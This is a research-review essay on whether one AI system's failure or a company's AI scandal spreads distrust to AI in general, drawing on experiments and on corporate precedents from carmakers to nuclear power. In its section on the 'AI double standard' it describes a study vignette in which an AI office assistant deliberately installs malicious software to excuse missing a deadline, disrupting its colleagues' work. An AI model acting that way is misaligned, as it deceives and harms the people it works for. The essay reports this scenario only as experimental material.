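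A chatbot is therefore the closest thing the public has to a typical example of AI, so a scandal over one should seem to reveal more about AI in general than a scandal over an insurer's risk scores. However, most people first thought of something else, or of nothing in particular. The question also allowed only a first thought, and two people who both name ChatGPT may disagree about whether its mistakes have any bearing on a hospital scanner.

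In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…" in surveys between May 2023 and August 2024. They collected 11,790 valid answers and sorted most of them into 20 groups. Some people compared AI to a tool or a library, others to a friend, a brain or a god. People who compared it to a thief tended to trust AI less, while those who chose a brain or a god tended to trust it more. The choice of metaphor, together with how human, warm and competent it made AI seem, accounted for about a fifth of the variation in trust.

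Americans don't share a single picture of AI, but each person may still have one. The question somewhat encouraged this by asking everyone to sum up AI in one comparison. Someone who thinks of AI as a thief may think that of every product labeled AI. "Thief" also suggests a complaint about conduct, perhaps that companies trained models on artists' work without permission, though it could equally refer to AI taking jobs.

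People distinguish between AI products when researchers ask them to compare products. In *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?*, Inie (2024) showed more than 450 people from over 30 countries pairs of invented products and asked which they would trust more, and why. One pair was an app that checks photographs for skin conditions and an app that checks speech for signs of dementia. Participants wrote almost 3,000 explanations, citing accuracy, privacy and the risk of bias, among other things. A South African participant disliked how much personal data one product collected but expected it to be more accurate for that reason. However, being asked to compare products prompts people to look for differences, and someone who glances at a headline about an AI scandal may not look for them.

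Personal experience should also limit spillover. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 36% of adults said they interact with AI at least several times a day. Using a chatbot every day for a year gives a person much better evidence about it than a news story about another company's product does. That experience helps less in judging an AI system that someone else uses, such as one that screens job applications.

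### When blame stays with the company

People who see AI as only a tool may blame whoever chose to use it and think no worse of AI as a whole.

*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) reports a vignette experiment with 513 Americans that tested whom people are willing to blame. In the story, "Jarvis" uses a new fertiliser on a farm that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that makes its own decisions. The versions also differ in whether Jarvis knows about the pollution and whether local people become seriously ill or are unharmed, which depends on the weather.

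Blame depended most on whether Jarvis, the agent participants were judging, knew of the danger. Participants blamed the company about as much as the human employee, but when people fell ill they blamed the robot less than either. Oddly, they blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did, although that difference was only just statistically significant when the robot knew of the danger and not significant when it did not. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once somebody has been hurt, people look for a human who is really responsible. The experiment could not confirm this because participants judged only Jarvis, not the farming company in the background.

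Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi (2021) found in *When Algorithms Fail* that people judge a company less harshly when an algorithm makes a mistake than when a person does. In one of their experiments, 403 people read about an investment firm. When nothing had gone wrong, they rated the firm about equally whether it relied on algorithms (5.55) or employees (5.31). When an error had lost customers money, the average rating was 4.55 if an algorithm had made the error and 3.63 if a manager had.

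The leniency also affected how much people donated. Another 157 participants read that an electronics retailer had used the phrase "Chinese virus" in a fundraising advert during the Covid pandemic. They could then donate some of their $1.50 payment for the study through the retailer. Those who read that an algorithm had designed the advert gave an average of 21 cents, compared with 8 cents among those who read that managers had designed it.

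Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi explain that people see an algorithm as less able than a person to form intentions and act on them, so they hold it less responsible for the harm and their opinion of the brand suffers less. On this account, people assign less blame overall, rather than simply shifting it from the company to the algorithm. Many participants also seem to have doubted that the error was purely mechanical. When asked how far a human at the retailer had caused the problem, those who had read about an algorithm gave an average of 5.8 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for those who had read about managers.

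However, people can lose trust without blaming anyone. After a bridge collapses, for example, drivers may avoid others of the same design even though they don't blame the bridge. The participants who forgave the investment firm could have become warier of financial algorithms, but the experiments would not have detected this change because they measured opinions of the brand.

People may also be less forgiving of companies that use today's AI. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi found that people were less forgiving when the algorithm had human characteristics or used machine learning, and when its task was subjective or interactive. A customer-service chatbot with a friendly name fits most of that description, so people may be least forgiving about the kind of AI they think of first.

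Where the leniency does apply, it gives a company a reason to blame its software. Announcing that "the algorithm made a mistake" could soften the public's view of the company while giving people grounds to doubt the algorithms that everyone else uses. The chief executive of the company that owns the *Sun-Times* did the opposite and emphasised the choices that people had made.

### Healthy and misplaced distrust

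Distrust can be healthy, as in the example of the health insurer. Paaßen and colleagues add that trust and distrust can exist together. It is sensible to trust a system with the tasks it was trained for and distrust it with others, and an honest explanation of how it works may rightly make people more cautious. Distrust can also lead people to examine things they would otherwise take for granted.

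Knowles and colleagues argue that much public distrust of AI is a reasonable response to systems that wrongly treat people as untrustworthy. When Indiana automated its welfare decisions, thousands of people lost benefits they were entitled to. In the Netherlands, a system for detecting childcare benefit fraud led to false accusations that drove families deep into debt, and some had their children taken away. Britain's Post Office relied on faulty accounting software when it accused people who ran its branches of stealing, and more than 700 of them faced prosecution.

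Knowles and colleagues argue that it is understandable for someone harmed by one system's mistake to worry that another system will make the same kind of mistake. They did not test this theory of public opinion with a survey. Their cases come from government and the state-owned Post Office, whose software was not AI in the usual sense. But the victims could not inspect the systems or opt out of them, and customers rejected by a bank's or insurer's system often can't either.

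Misplaced distrust also harms people. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi cite research in which people preferred a human to an imperfect algorithm even when this led to worse results. If a newspaper's AI-generated list of imaginary books leads a patient to refuse an accurate diagnostic system, the newspaper's carelessness has harmed that patient. Cheng and colleagues warn that too little trust leads to missed opportunities and too much leads to over-reliance. They add that public fear can draw attention away from existing harms, such as surveillance, and toward speculative ones.

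How readily people should generalise from one company's conduct depends partly on how much a mistake would harm them. Someone who ignores a good restaurant recommendation loses very little. Someone who refuses a sound diagnosis may lose a great deal, and so may someone who accepts an insurer's inflated risk score without question, so no single level of trust in AI would suit all three.

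## Does one AI system's failure lower trust in other AI systems?

Experiments suggest it does, at least for a short time. People who have just read about one AI's failure or misconduct think worse of other AIs, and in most of the experiments they generalise more readily about AI than about people. The effect is usually moderate, and in one experiment it almost disappeared when people learned the systems were different. People who watch an AI at work and see how often it is right react less to its errors than one might expect.

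### Algorithmic transference

Algorithmic transference is the tendency to generalise one algorithm's failure to other algorithms more than one person's failure to other people. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) coined the term in *Algorithmic Transference* to describe the results of 13 studies with 3,724 participants. They preregistered their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. All the stories they used were about government services, such as disability benefits, rather than companies.

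The first three studies used real news articles. One article described how Arkansas cut home care for Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32. Half the participants read that an algorithm had made the decision, and the other half that a person had. The first group then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm working for Kentucky was to make wrong calculations, while the second group rated a person doing the same job. The other two studies used the same design.

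| Study | Participants | Failure in the article | Expected error, another algorithm | Expected error, another person | Effect size (*d*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1a | 205 online workers | Cuts to a disabled woman's care | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| 1b | 300 people, matched to the US population | Wrong benefit payments in Britain | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| 1c | 202 people with a background in technology | False accusations of benefit fraud | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |

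The effect size is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. With an effect size of 0.35, a randomly chosen reader of the algorithm story would expect more errors than a randomly chosen reader of the other story about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if it made no difference which story people read. The difference is modest but was nearly identical in all three studies. It was as large among people who worked or had trained in technology as among everyone else.

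Every participant read about a failure, so the studies cannot show how much the articles lowered anyone's trust. They show only that people expected more errors from the second algorithm than from the second person. Some of that gap may have existed beforehand, if people already thought algorithms miscalculate benefits more often than clerks do. In later studies, Longoni and colleagues told everyone that between 35% and 40% of benefit calculations are inaccurate, but that figure covered all calculations, so participants could still have believed algorithms made more than their share of the errors.

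### Do algorithms seem alike?

Longoni and colleagues argue that the gap arises because people see algorithms as a group they don't belong to, and so as much alike. In a preliminary survey, respondents rated algorithms 1.86 out of 7 for belonging to the same group as themselves, compared with 5.34 for people who did the same jobs as the algorithms.

Study 2 tested this explanation with 502 people, who read that either an algorithm or a person in Michigan had miscalculated most of the unemployment benefits they handled. Participants predicted how well another algorithm or person would do in Arkansas, then rated how similar such algorithms or people were to each other. They rated algorithms as more similar to each other than people (5.60 and 4.46). The difference between the predictions was smaller (5.44 for algorithms and 4.77 for people).

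Perceived similarity accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap between the predictions, according to a mediation test, which estimates how much of a difference between two groups is due to a third factor. The remaining 0.19 points could have been due to chance. Participants' views on whether the cause of the error lay inside or outside the algorithm or person explained almost none of the gap. The gap also didn't depend on how much participants knew about AI, as measured by a quiz of 16 multiple-choice questions. The average score was 9.9, compared with about 5 expected from guessing.

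The mediation test is not conclusive, because participants rated similarity after making their predictions. Someone who had just predicted that the Arkansas algorithm would fail too might have called algorithms similar in order to be consistent.

Study 3 avoided this problem by varying how similar the algorithms seemed. Half of its 403 participants read that states rely on different contractors and that the resulting algorithms "share very few similarities". Among participants who did not read this, the expected error was 5.28 for another algorithm and 4.39 for another person. Among those who did, the figures were 4.64 and 4.45, a gap small enough to be due to chance. If people had simply disliked algorithms or expected more errors from them, a clear gap should have appeared in both groups.

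This is the best evidence that perceived similarity matters, but the message more or less told participants what to conclude by adding that the algorithms would be hard to put in one homogeneous group. People would be less ready to accept such a message from a company trying to distance itself from a rival's scandal.

According to the paper's subtitle, people "overgeneralize" AI failures, but the experiments did not measure how much generalisation would have been justified. Longoni and colleagues argue that government systems are unlikely to be alike, because agencies build their own or buy them from various contractors. That is reasonable, but separately built systems can still share faults, so a state that sees its neighbour's algorithm get most benefits wrong has good reason to check its own carefully before installing it.

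Transference also depended on people's general attitude to technology. The 400 participants in Study 4 first rated their agreement with statements such as "Technology always seems to fail at the worst possible time". Their average discomfort score was 3.41 on a five-point scale, and transference was statistically significant only among people who scored above 3.17. A scandal may therefore mostly confirm the suspicions of people who were already uneasy about technology. However, Longoni and colleagues measured discomfort rather than changing it, so a related trait could be responsible.

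### When a person has the final decision

Human oversight removed the gap in Study 5, which had 304 participants. Those who read about a Michigan algorithm's failure rated the expected error of an Ohio algorithm at 5.39. The rating was 4.30 if the Ohio algorithm made a first calculation and a person made the final decision. This did not differ significantly from the 4.60 that other participants gave a human official after reading about a human failure.

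Longoni and colleagues think that people stop seeing AI as an outsider when it works with a human. A simpler explanation is that people expect the human to catch the AI's mistakes. In that case, they may think just as badly of the AI but worry less about its effects.

The study varied oversight only at the second agency, so it did not test whether people generalise less from a failure that happened under human supervision, as in many corporate cases. Several people handled the false reading list in the *Chicago Sun-Times*, and readers who know that may doubt that oversight helps much.

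### From expecting errors to avoiding services

People who expect an algorithm to make mistakes may avoid services that use one. In three of their studies, Longoni and colleagues told participants that either an algorithm or a person had failed elsewhere, then asked how likely they would be to apply for help from an agency that used the same kind of worker. On seven-point scales, the algorithm groups were more reluctant by about half a point for disability benefits, one point for family assistance, and 0.8 points for help with consumer complaints. The family assistance study recruited parents and pregnant women, to whom the question was more relevant than to most people.

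Participants' expectation of errors explained only about a quarter to a third of this reluctance. They may also have disliked the idea of an algorithm handling their case, and might have felt that way even without reading about a failure.

A study of 200 people asked about trust directly and found a much bigger difference. Participants read that an algorithm or a person working for the police in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had failed at monitoring and preventing child abuse. They then rated their trust in the police in Rhode Island, supposing that the department there also used an algorithm or a person. Trust averaged 2.52 out of 7 in the algorithm group and 4.02 in the human group, an effect size of 1.13. Again, expected errors explained only about a quarter of the difference. Many people would presumably be wary of a police force that left child protection to an algorithm, even if they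 hadn't read about a failure elsewhere.

### The AI double standard

In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) included participants who read about no wrongdoing, so their experiments can show how much one AI's conduct changes people's opinion of other AIs. By "double standard", they mean that one AI's misconduct damages the standing of AIs as a group, but one human's misconduct does not damage the standing of humans as a group.

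Their story was about an office assistant, human or AI, whose department has an important deadline. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloads malicious software onto the company's equipment to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. This disrupts its colleagues' work, and many of them get told off. In the neutral version, the assistant follows standard procedure to download some specialised software, and nothing goes wrong. Participants then rated how likely the assistant and the group it belonged to were to do various good and bad things, such as breaking the law against instructions.

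In the first experiment, 720 participants rated how likely chatbot assistants or human personal assistants were to act immorally, on a scale from 1 to 7. In the second, 684 participants did the same for AIs or humans "in general". The table gives the average ratings.

| Group | After the neutral story | After the sabotage | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot assistants (Study 1) | 2.74 | 3.93 | +1.19 |
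| Human personal assistants (Study 1) | 2.67 | 3.49 | +0.82 |
| AIs in general (Study 2) | 2.51 | 3.61 | +1.10 |
| Humans in general (Study 2) | 4.05 | 4.15 | +0.10 |

In Study 2, a single act of sabotage clearly lowered people's opinion of AIs in general but hardly affected their opinion of humans. Because participants rated both groups, Manoli and colleagues could check whether the story had lowered their opinion of everyone. After accounting for this, they found results consistent with the main finding.

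Even after the sabotage, participants thought AIs in general were less likely to act immorally than humans in general, so the double standard was in how much their opinions changed. Ratings of how much AIs deserve moral concern fell from 4.28 to 3.65, while ratings of how likely AIs were to behave well fell only from 4.95 to 4.73.

Study 1 found no significant double standard. Opinion of chatbots fell somewhat more than opinion of human assistants, but the difference could have been due to chance. People evidently generalise about humans too when the group is as narrow as an occupation. An occupation may be a more useful comparison than humanity for judging corporate misuse, because the natural human equivalent of an AI scandal is a scandal among bankers or estate agents, which few people would take as evidence about humans in general.

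Manoli and colleagues suggest that the human assistant in Study 2 seemed less typical of its group. They had named the assistant Ezal, broadened the groups, and asked everyone to rate both AIs and humans. Because they made these changes together, the experiments cannot show which one mattered.

Study 2 also measured opinion of the assistant itself, so its results give the ratio of spillover to direct damage, which the statistical model uses to estimate perceived similarity. The AI's sabotage raised its own immorality rating by 2.79 points and the rating of AIs in general by 1.10 points, a ratio of 39%. A human's sabotage raised the corresponding ratings for humans by 2.88 and 0.10 points, a ratio of about 3%. Participants therefore treated the AI's behaviour as partly typical of AIs, but attributed most of it to that particular assistant.

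The ratio would also be higher for AI if people were less sure what AIs are like. Most adults have had decades to form an opinion of humanity, and one more person behaving badly does not change it. Manoli and colleagues similarly suggest that people lack the experience to have stable moral expectations of AI. If this is right, the effect should weaken as people get to know AI, even if they still think that AI systems are much alike.

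### What people learn from using AI

*One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) describes an experiment in which people experience an algorithm's failure instead of reading about it. They do several tasks with the help of different algorithms, to test whether one algorithm's poor performance puts them off the others. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports that people in this experiment were less willing to use unrelated algorithms after one performed badly.

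Biswas and colleagues studied the narrower question of how far opinions of a single AI carry over from one task to another. Their 240 participants were given ten questions each on grammar, trip planning and pictures, in random order. For each question, they chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI do it, saw the correct answer, and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right. They did not know that the researchers had fixed the AI's accuracy at 30% for grammar, 60% for travel and 90% for pictures.

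Participants' estimates partly carried over from one task to the next. An estimate 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted an estimate about 3 points higher at the start of the next, so two people who finished the grammar task at 20% and 60% would start the travel task about 12 points apart. Some of this link probably reflects temperament, since people who are optimistic about AI will give high estimates throughout. However, the AI's actual accuracy in the previous task also predicted the next starting estimate when the analysis left out what people had come to believe. Temperament cannot explain that, because the order of the tasks was random.

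Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as the rational response. That seems too strict, because all three tasks involved the same assistant, and a user who sees it get seven out of ten grammar questions wrong learns something about how well it was built. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) offers better evidence of a mistake, reporting that people expected an AI agent's different abilities to be closely related even after seeing evidence that they were not.

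Within each task, participants changed their estimates by only about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability. They reacted too little to both errors and successes. The government stories may have had a stronger effect because each described one serious failure and no successes.

People were still cautious about an AI tool after seeing it make errors when money was at stake. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 Americans saw an AI tool draw ten diagrams and get one, three or five of them wrong. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success would earn them 50 cents. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

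At the success rates participants had just seen, each chance to use the tool would have been worth 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five. That is a drop of 20 cents, but bids fell by only 6 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have expected worse results than in the demonstration. Even so, those who had seen it fail half the time were willing to pay a reasonable price to use it.

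### Mistakes that a person would not make

The kind of error may matter as well as the number. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people judge AI by what humans find easy. A person who cannot do simple sums will not manage calculus, so failing an easy task is strong evidence of general incompetence in a human. But AI can fail at things a child can do while succeeding at things most adults cannot. In their laboratory experiments, people still assumed that tasks hard for humans are also hard for AI, which distorted their expectations and could lead them to reject a useful system.

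The invented books on the *Sun-Times* list show how this could happen. If a human critic recommended ten books that did not exist, editors would assume the critic was dishonest or seriously unwell and would stop trusting that person with other work. A language model that makes the same mistake may still be good at translation, so readers who judge it as they would a person will infer too much from the list about its other abilities.

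Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes an earlier summary of the research, which also describes a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice. Users drew strong conclusions from unhelpful answers that seemed less human, even though these were no more informative about the AI than other unhelpful answers.

Anthis and colleagues expected to find the same pattern in their diagram experiment, where the errors were on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Average bids were 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a questionnaire, however, participants' expectations of how useful AI would be fell slightly more after errors on simple diagrams. People may therefore think less of a tool that fails at easy things without becoming much less willing to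 use it.

Whether an error looks foolish may depend on how much the observer knows. In four experiments, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman found that people relied less on algorithms after seeing them make "blatant" mistakes, meaning ones that even people with limited expertise confidently recognise. Giving people more expertise weakened this effect in the first experiment, perhaps because people who can judge an algorithm's other answers have less need to judge it by its most obvious mistake. An incorrectly drawn diagram with three boxes may not have seemed blatant enough to produce the effect.

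All of this work on types of error concerns opinions of the AI that made the mistake. It applies to other systems only if people see the mistake as typical of AI, which they may well do if no human would have made it.

### Alike, unable to learn, or hard to work with

Researchers have proposed at least three reasons why failures spread. Longoni and colleagues emphasise that algorithms seem alike. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) instead attributes the pattern to a belief that AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its errors. In all four of its experiments, which covered different settings, people generalised more from AI errors than from comparable human errors. Richardson and colleagues point to "human-AI collective efficacy", roughly people's confidence in what they and AI can achieve together.

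The belief that AI cannot learn most obviously explains why people would expect the same system to fail again. It also explains why they would expect other systems to fail, if they think all AI systems are equally rigid. On this view, a clerk might notice that a case is unusual and ask a colleague, but an algorithm will apply its rule regardless. This explanation is compatible with perceived similarity, since rigidity may be what people think AI systems have in common. As some independent support, Longoni and colleagues cite earlier research in which people lost more confidence in an algorithm than in a human adviser after seeing each make a mistake, unless the algorithm could learn.

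Someone who has struggled with one chatbot may give up on the next because they doubt their own ability to get good results from any of them. This explanation fits people who use AI, as in the experiment by Richardson and colleagues. It doesn't fit the benefits studies well, because participants only read about algorithms and would not have had to work with one.

The three explanations lead to different predictions. If similarity matters most, good news about one system should affect trust in others as easily as bad news does, and people should care a lot about who built each one. If the problem is that AI seems unable to learn, showing that developers had fixed a fault should help, even if people still thought all AI was much the same. And if users have lost confidence in themselves as well as in the technology, a little practice with a system that works might help more than any announcement.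 Longoni and colleagues found that information about differences between systems worked. But they used only stories about failures, so they could not tell whether one algorithm's success would improve the reputation of others.

### From a story about an algorithm to a corporate scandal

The government studies and those by Manoli and colleagues were vignette experiments, in which participants read short scenarios and gave ratings immediately. None of the studies checked a month later whether the effect had lasted, a test that Manoli and colleagues recommend. Participants in most of the benefits studies received 35 or 40 cents and did not have to apply for anything. In their second experiment, Manoli and colleagues recruited 866 people and excluded 182 who did not finish or who failed attention and comprehension checks, such as a question about whether the assistant was human. Outside an experiment,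 many people who skim a story will miss that AI was involved.

The benefits studies are also dated. Longoni and colleagues published them online in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, when few people had knowingly used "an algorithm". Everyday experience of chatbots may have weakened the effect since then.

Manoli and colleagues asked about morality rather than trust. A person might think AIs more capable of sabotage than before but still rely on one to check spelling. In addition, the assistant committed sabotage out of malice, whereas companies are usually accused of using AI carelessly or to save money.

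In nearly all of these experiments the wrongdoer was the AI system, not a company that had decided to use it. One of the studies by Longoni and colleagues came closer to testing a company's failure. Its 299 participants read that an algorithm, a person or a brand had miscalculated benefits, then rated how likely another algorithm, person or brand was to make the same kind of error. The average ratings were 5.14 for algorithms, 4.46 for people and 4.21 for brands, and the difference between people and brands could have been due to chance. When asked who had really made the brand's decisions, participants mostly said people, with an average of 5.97 on a scale where 7 meant people.

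A scandal may therefore spread less if the public attributes it to a company rather than to an algorithm. But the participants who read about a brand's failure rated another brand, not algorithms, and Longoni and colleagues did not tell them that the first brand had used an algorithm.

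## Have corporate scandals damaged whole industries and technologies before?

Innocent competitors have often lost sales, investors or share value because of a scandal at another company. There is much less evidence that a company's conduct has turned the public against a whole technology. Support for nuclear power and self-driving cars fell after accidents, but it is hard to separate fear of the technology from anger at the companies involved. Genetically modified food is the closest example of a technology harmed by one company's reputation, though the company was probably only one of several causes.

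### Carmakers, toymakers and fund managers

In September 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that cut emissions properly only during tests. In *Firms and Collective Reputation*, Rüdiger Bachmann and colleagues compared US sales of the other German makers, mainly BMW and Mercedes-Benz, with those of non-German makers before and after the announcement. They found that the German makers' sales fell relative to the others', and they estimated the lost revenue in the billions of dollars.

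This case isolates the effect of misconduct about as well as any precedent. The cars had not crashed or broken down, and sales of Japanese and American cars give a reasonable idea of how German cars would have sold without the fraud. Diesels were only a small part of BMW's and Mercedes-Benz's US sales, so a new dislike of diesel engines cannot explain much of the loss. Buyers seem to have taken the fraud as evidence about German carmakers in general.

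In 2007, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued more than 200 recalls of toys and other children's products. Most of the recalled toys contained too much lead and came from factories in China. Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2009), in *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*, used three years of monthly sales of infant and preschool toys to test whether the recalls affected sales of other toys. Shops stop selling a toy as soon as its maker recalls it, and 78% of the recalled toys had already left the market, so any later fall in sales had to come from toys that had not been recalled.

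Manufacturers with no recalls sold about 25% fewer of these toys at Christmas 2007 than in earlier years. Mattel, the largest maker, had 12 recalls, and its sales fell 18%, less than the market as a whole. Tomy and Russ Berrie had no recalls, and their sales fell more than the market. Parents avoided the types of toy that a company had recalled, and sales of those types fell by about 30% compared with the same company's other toys. But a company's recalls did not hurt sales of its other toys. Perhaps parents thought lead paint on a toy train was no reason to distrust a plush rabbit from the same company, or perhaps they did not know that Mattel makes Fisher-Price toys.

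The toy study's weak point is its comparison group. In a Harris poll that October, 91% of American adults had heard about the recalls, so Freedman and colleagues had no unaffected toymakers to use as a comparison and used earlier years instead. They say their data cannot show how much of the fall the recalls caused. Video game sales rose by about 43% and book sales were flat, which counts against a general slump in spending. A third of the adults in the Harris poll also said they would buy fewer toys. The size of the fall is less certain than its direction, though. The whole market shrank by 25% after an adjustment for strong sales early in 2007, but by 13% without it. The final version of the study (Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, 2012) still reported large losses for manufacturers with no recalls.

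Toy recalls with fewer than ten news stories had no detectable effect on sales, but those with more than a hundred were associated with a drop of about a third in the company's sales of that type of toy. All the heavily covered recalls were Mattel's, so the difference might be partly due to something about Mattel.

The toy recalls are also a less clear-cut case of misconduct than Volkswagen's fraud. Parents may have avoided toys simply because lead is poisonous, whether the manufacturer was careless or unlucky. Making toys in China was also common in the industry, so it was sensible to wonder whether other manufacturers' toys were safe. In the statistical model, this means the shared part of quality was large.

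A Swedish scandal offers some evidence on whether people generalised too far. Skandia, a big insurer and fund manager, lost its chief executive and its board after revelations about its managers' conduct. Stefan Jonsson, Takako Fujiwara-Greve and Henrich Greve found in *Undeserved Loss* that investors also withdrew money from fund companies that had no part in the affair. According to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, these firms did not later earn lower returns, and some investors who left during the worst press coverage may have missed unusually good returns. The suspicion was therefore wrong as a prediction of performance, though some investors may have been worried about honesty rather than returns.

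### When a rival gains

A scandal also leads customers to look for alternatives. INSEAD Knowledge's *When Scandal Hits, It Pays to Resemble the Villain* describes a study of 242 American software companies from 1991 to 2001, when the financial regulator took 16 enforcement actions over misleading accounts. In the three days around each announcement, the accused company's shares fell by about 31% relative to what the market would predict, and its peers' shares fell by about 2%. But the five or six companies whose products overlapped almost completely with the accused company's gained value.

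The peers' average loss was about 6% of the accused company's. In the office-sabotage experiment by Manoli and colleagues, the corresponding ratio for AI was 39%. The two figures measure different things, since share prices also reflect expected fines and the business that rivals hope to gain. Suspicion may therefore have spread more than the peers' average loss of 2% suggests, with the prospect of new customers partly offsetting its effect.

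The researchers suspected that less expert investors cause the general fall by assuming guilt by association. Consistent with this, hedge funds and mutual funds bought more shares in an accused company's closest competitors, while banks and insurers did not. This evidence is indirect because the study left out private investors, the investors most like the general public.

Other studies disagree about who gains. *Financial Misrepresentation and Its Impact on Rivals* found that competitors profit from a fraud accusation in industries with little competition and lose in competitive ones, especially if outsiders cannot easily see into their affairs. Rice Business' *After Scandal, Where Do Clients Go Next* describes research on the Catholic Church's sexual abuse scandal that compared the Church's membership with that of 16 other Christian denominations in the United States. The denominations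 most likely to benefit offered something similar but had a reputation for stricter ethics.

The evidence so far concerns trust in companies and institutions. A driver who gave up on BMW in 2016 still drove a car. The evidence from cases where the technology itself was in question is messier.

### Genetically modified food and Monsanto

Food from genetically modified (GM) crops first went on sale in 1994, and major scientific academies regard it as no less safe than other food. *The state of the ‘GMO’ debate* lists food safety, corporate control of seeds, pesticides and the welfare of small farmers among the most common worries about GM food. Laboratory results would not resolve the worry about corporate control, because it is a complaint about companies.

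People who blame a company usually blame Monsanto, the American firm that sold seeds resistant to its own weedkiller. *The moderating role of perceived health risks* notes that writers often treat it as the symbol of the industry's faults. An opinion piece on the Genetic Literacy Project's website especially blames Monsanto's public relations. When Monsanto tried to sell its first GM products in Europe in 1996, British shoppers rebelled, supermarkets boycotted the food and tabloids wrote about "frankenfoods". The company then called the British the "sad sacks of Europe" for asking questions.

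Monsanto's insult surely did not help, but in this account shoppers had already rebelled, so it can at most have made things worse. The timing suggests another cause too. In March 1996, after years of official assurances that beef was safe, the British government announced that BSE, or mad cow disease, had probably spread to people. Anyone who had believed those assurances had reason to doubt the next one, regardless of which company was selling the seeds.

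It is also hard to blame Monsanto's conduct in Britain for negative opinion outside Europe. *The state of the 'GMO' debate* cites a 2016 survey in China in which 47% of respondents had a negative view of GM organisms and nearly 14% believed the technology was a form of bioterrorism aimed at their country.

Trust in the biotech industry and opinion of GM food have not moved closely together either. *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops* reports that Europeans put comparatively little trust in the industry, but that this trust rose sharply between 2005 and 2010, and by more than their trust in government or environmental groups. In 2010, GM food still had far more opponents than supporters in Europe. *Building public trust and acceptance towards spray-on RNAi biopesticides* does describe research that found a link among individuals. People who trusted the government less, or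 campaigning organisations more, had more negative attitudes to GM food, though the causation could run in either direction.

An experiment with oranges comes closer to testing how much the producer matters. *Impact of Producer and Use of Biotechonology on Consumer Willingness to Pay* reports on about 6,000 people in the United States, Spain, Germany and Austria, who each made nine choices between oranges at different prices. Some oranges involved no biotechnology, while others used biotechnology from a small family company, a university or a large multinational "such as Monsanto". The researchers used these choices to calculate how much cheaper a GM orange had to be for people to choose it over an ordinary one.

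Oranges typically cost about $2 a pound, and Americans wanted an average discount of $1.03 a pound to buy genetically modified (GM) ones if a multinational had developed the technology. The discount was $0.65 for a university and $0.48 for a family company. In Spain, and in Germany and Austria together, the family company's discount was also less than half the multinational's. More than half of the apparent aversion to the multinational's GM oranges therefore depended on who had developed the technology.

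This does not show that Monsanto's conduct was responsible. The experiment varied the type of company, and participants read nothing about what any company had done. It included no ordinary oranges from a multinational, so some people may prefer to buy from small firms, whatever they sell. Even for fruit from a family business, the discount was still large, at 48 cents, or about a quarter of the price.

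The researchers also measured participants' general distrust of corporations. Americans whose distrust was one standard deviation higher tended to want about 8 cents more off the multinational's oranges, 4 cents more off the family company's and 1 cent more off the university's. We would expect this order if feelings about companies affected judgements of the technology, but the amounts are small. People with stronger environmental values also tended to want bigger discounts, even when the seller was a family company.

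### Nuclear power after two accidents

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation, but the news frightened many people. In polls by CBS News and *The New York Times*, the share of Americans who approved of building more nuclear plants fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in April 1979.

Nearly two years separate those polls, and opposition to nuclear power had been growing before the accident, so the meltdown probably did not cause the whole drop. The plant's operator, Metropolitan Edison, gave mistaken reassurances in the first days, and a presidential commission later criticised its management and training, along with the regulator's. The effect of the company's conduct on public opinion is even harder to estimate, because people learned of the accident and the company's failings in the same few days. Many had also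 just seen *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, which opened less than two weeks before the accident.

After Chernobyl in 1986, approval in the same series fell to 34%. By 2008 it had recovered to 57%, which suggests that even a very bad reputation can fade if nothing else goes wrong for long enough. Then a tsunami struck the Fukushima plant in Japan in March 2011, three reactors melted down, and American approval fell to 43% within days.

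WIN-Gallup International, a network of polling firms, asked people in 47 countries that spring what they thought of nuclear energy and what they had thought before the accident. Support dropped from 57% to 49% overall and from 62% to 39% in Japan. The earlier figures rely on memory, and people who have changed their minds do not always remember their earlier views accurately.

Tepco, the company that ran Fukushima, gave the Japanese public good reasons to distrust it. It admitted in 2002 that it had falsified safety records, and an inquiry for the Japanese parliament called the 2011 disaster "manmade". This may help explain why support for nuclear power fell so much further in Japan, although Japan was also where people had to leave their homes. Elsewhere, other companies ran the reactors under other regulators, and most people had probably never heard of Tepco, so its record is unlikely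 to be the main thing they were reacting to. For them, Fukushima was evidence that reactors can melt down even in a rich country known for good engineering.

So neither accident shows how much corporate conduct alone affected support for nuclear power. Tepco's 2002 scandal would be a better test, because the company had deceived people without causing a disaster. A fall in support that autumn would have been hard to attribute to fear from a recent accident.

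### Self-driving cars after Uber and Cruise

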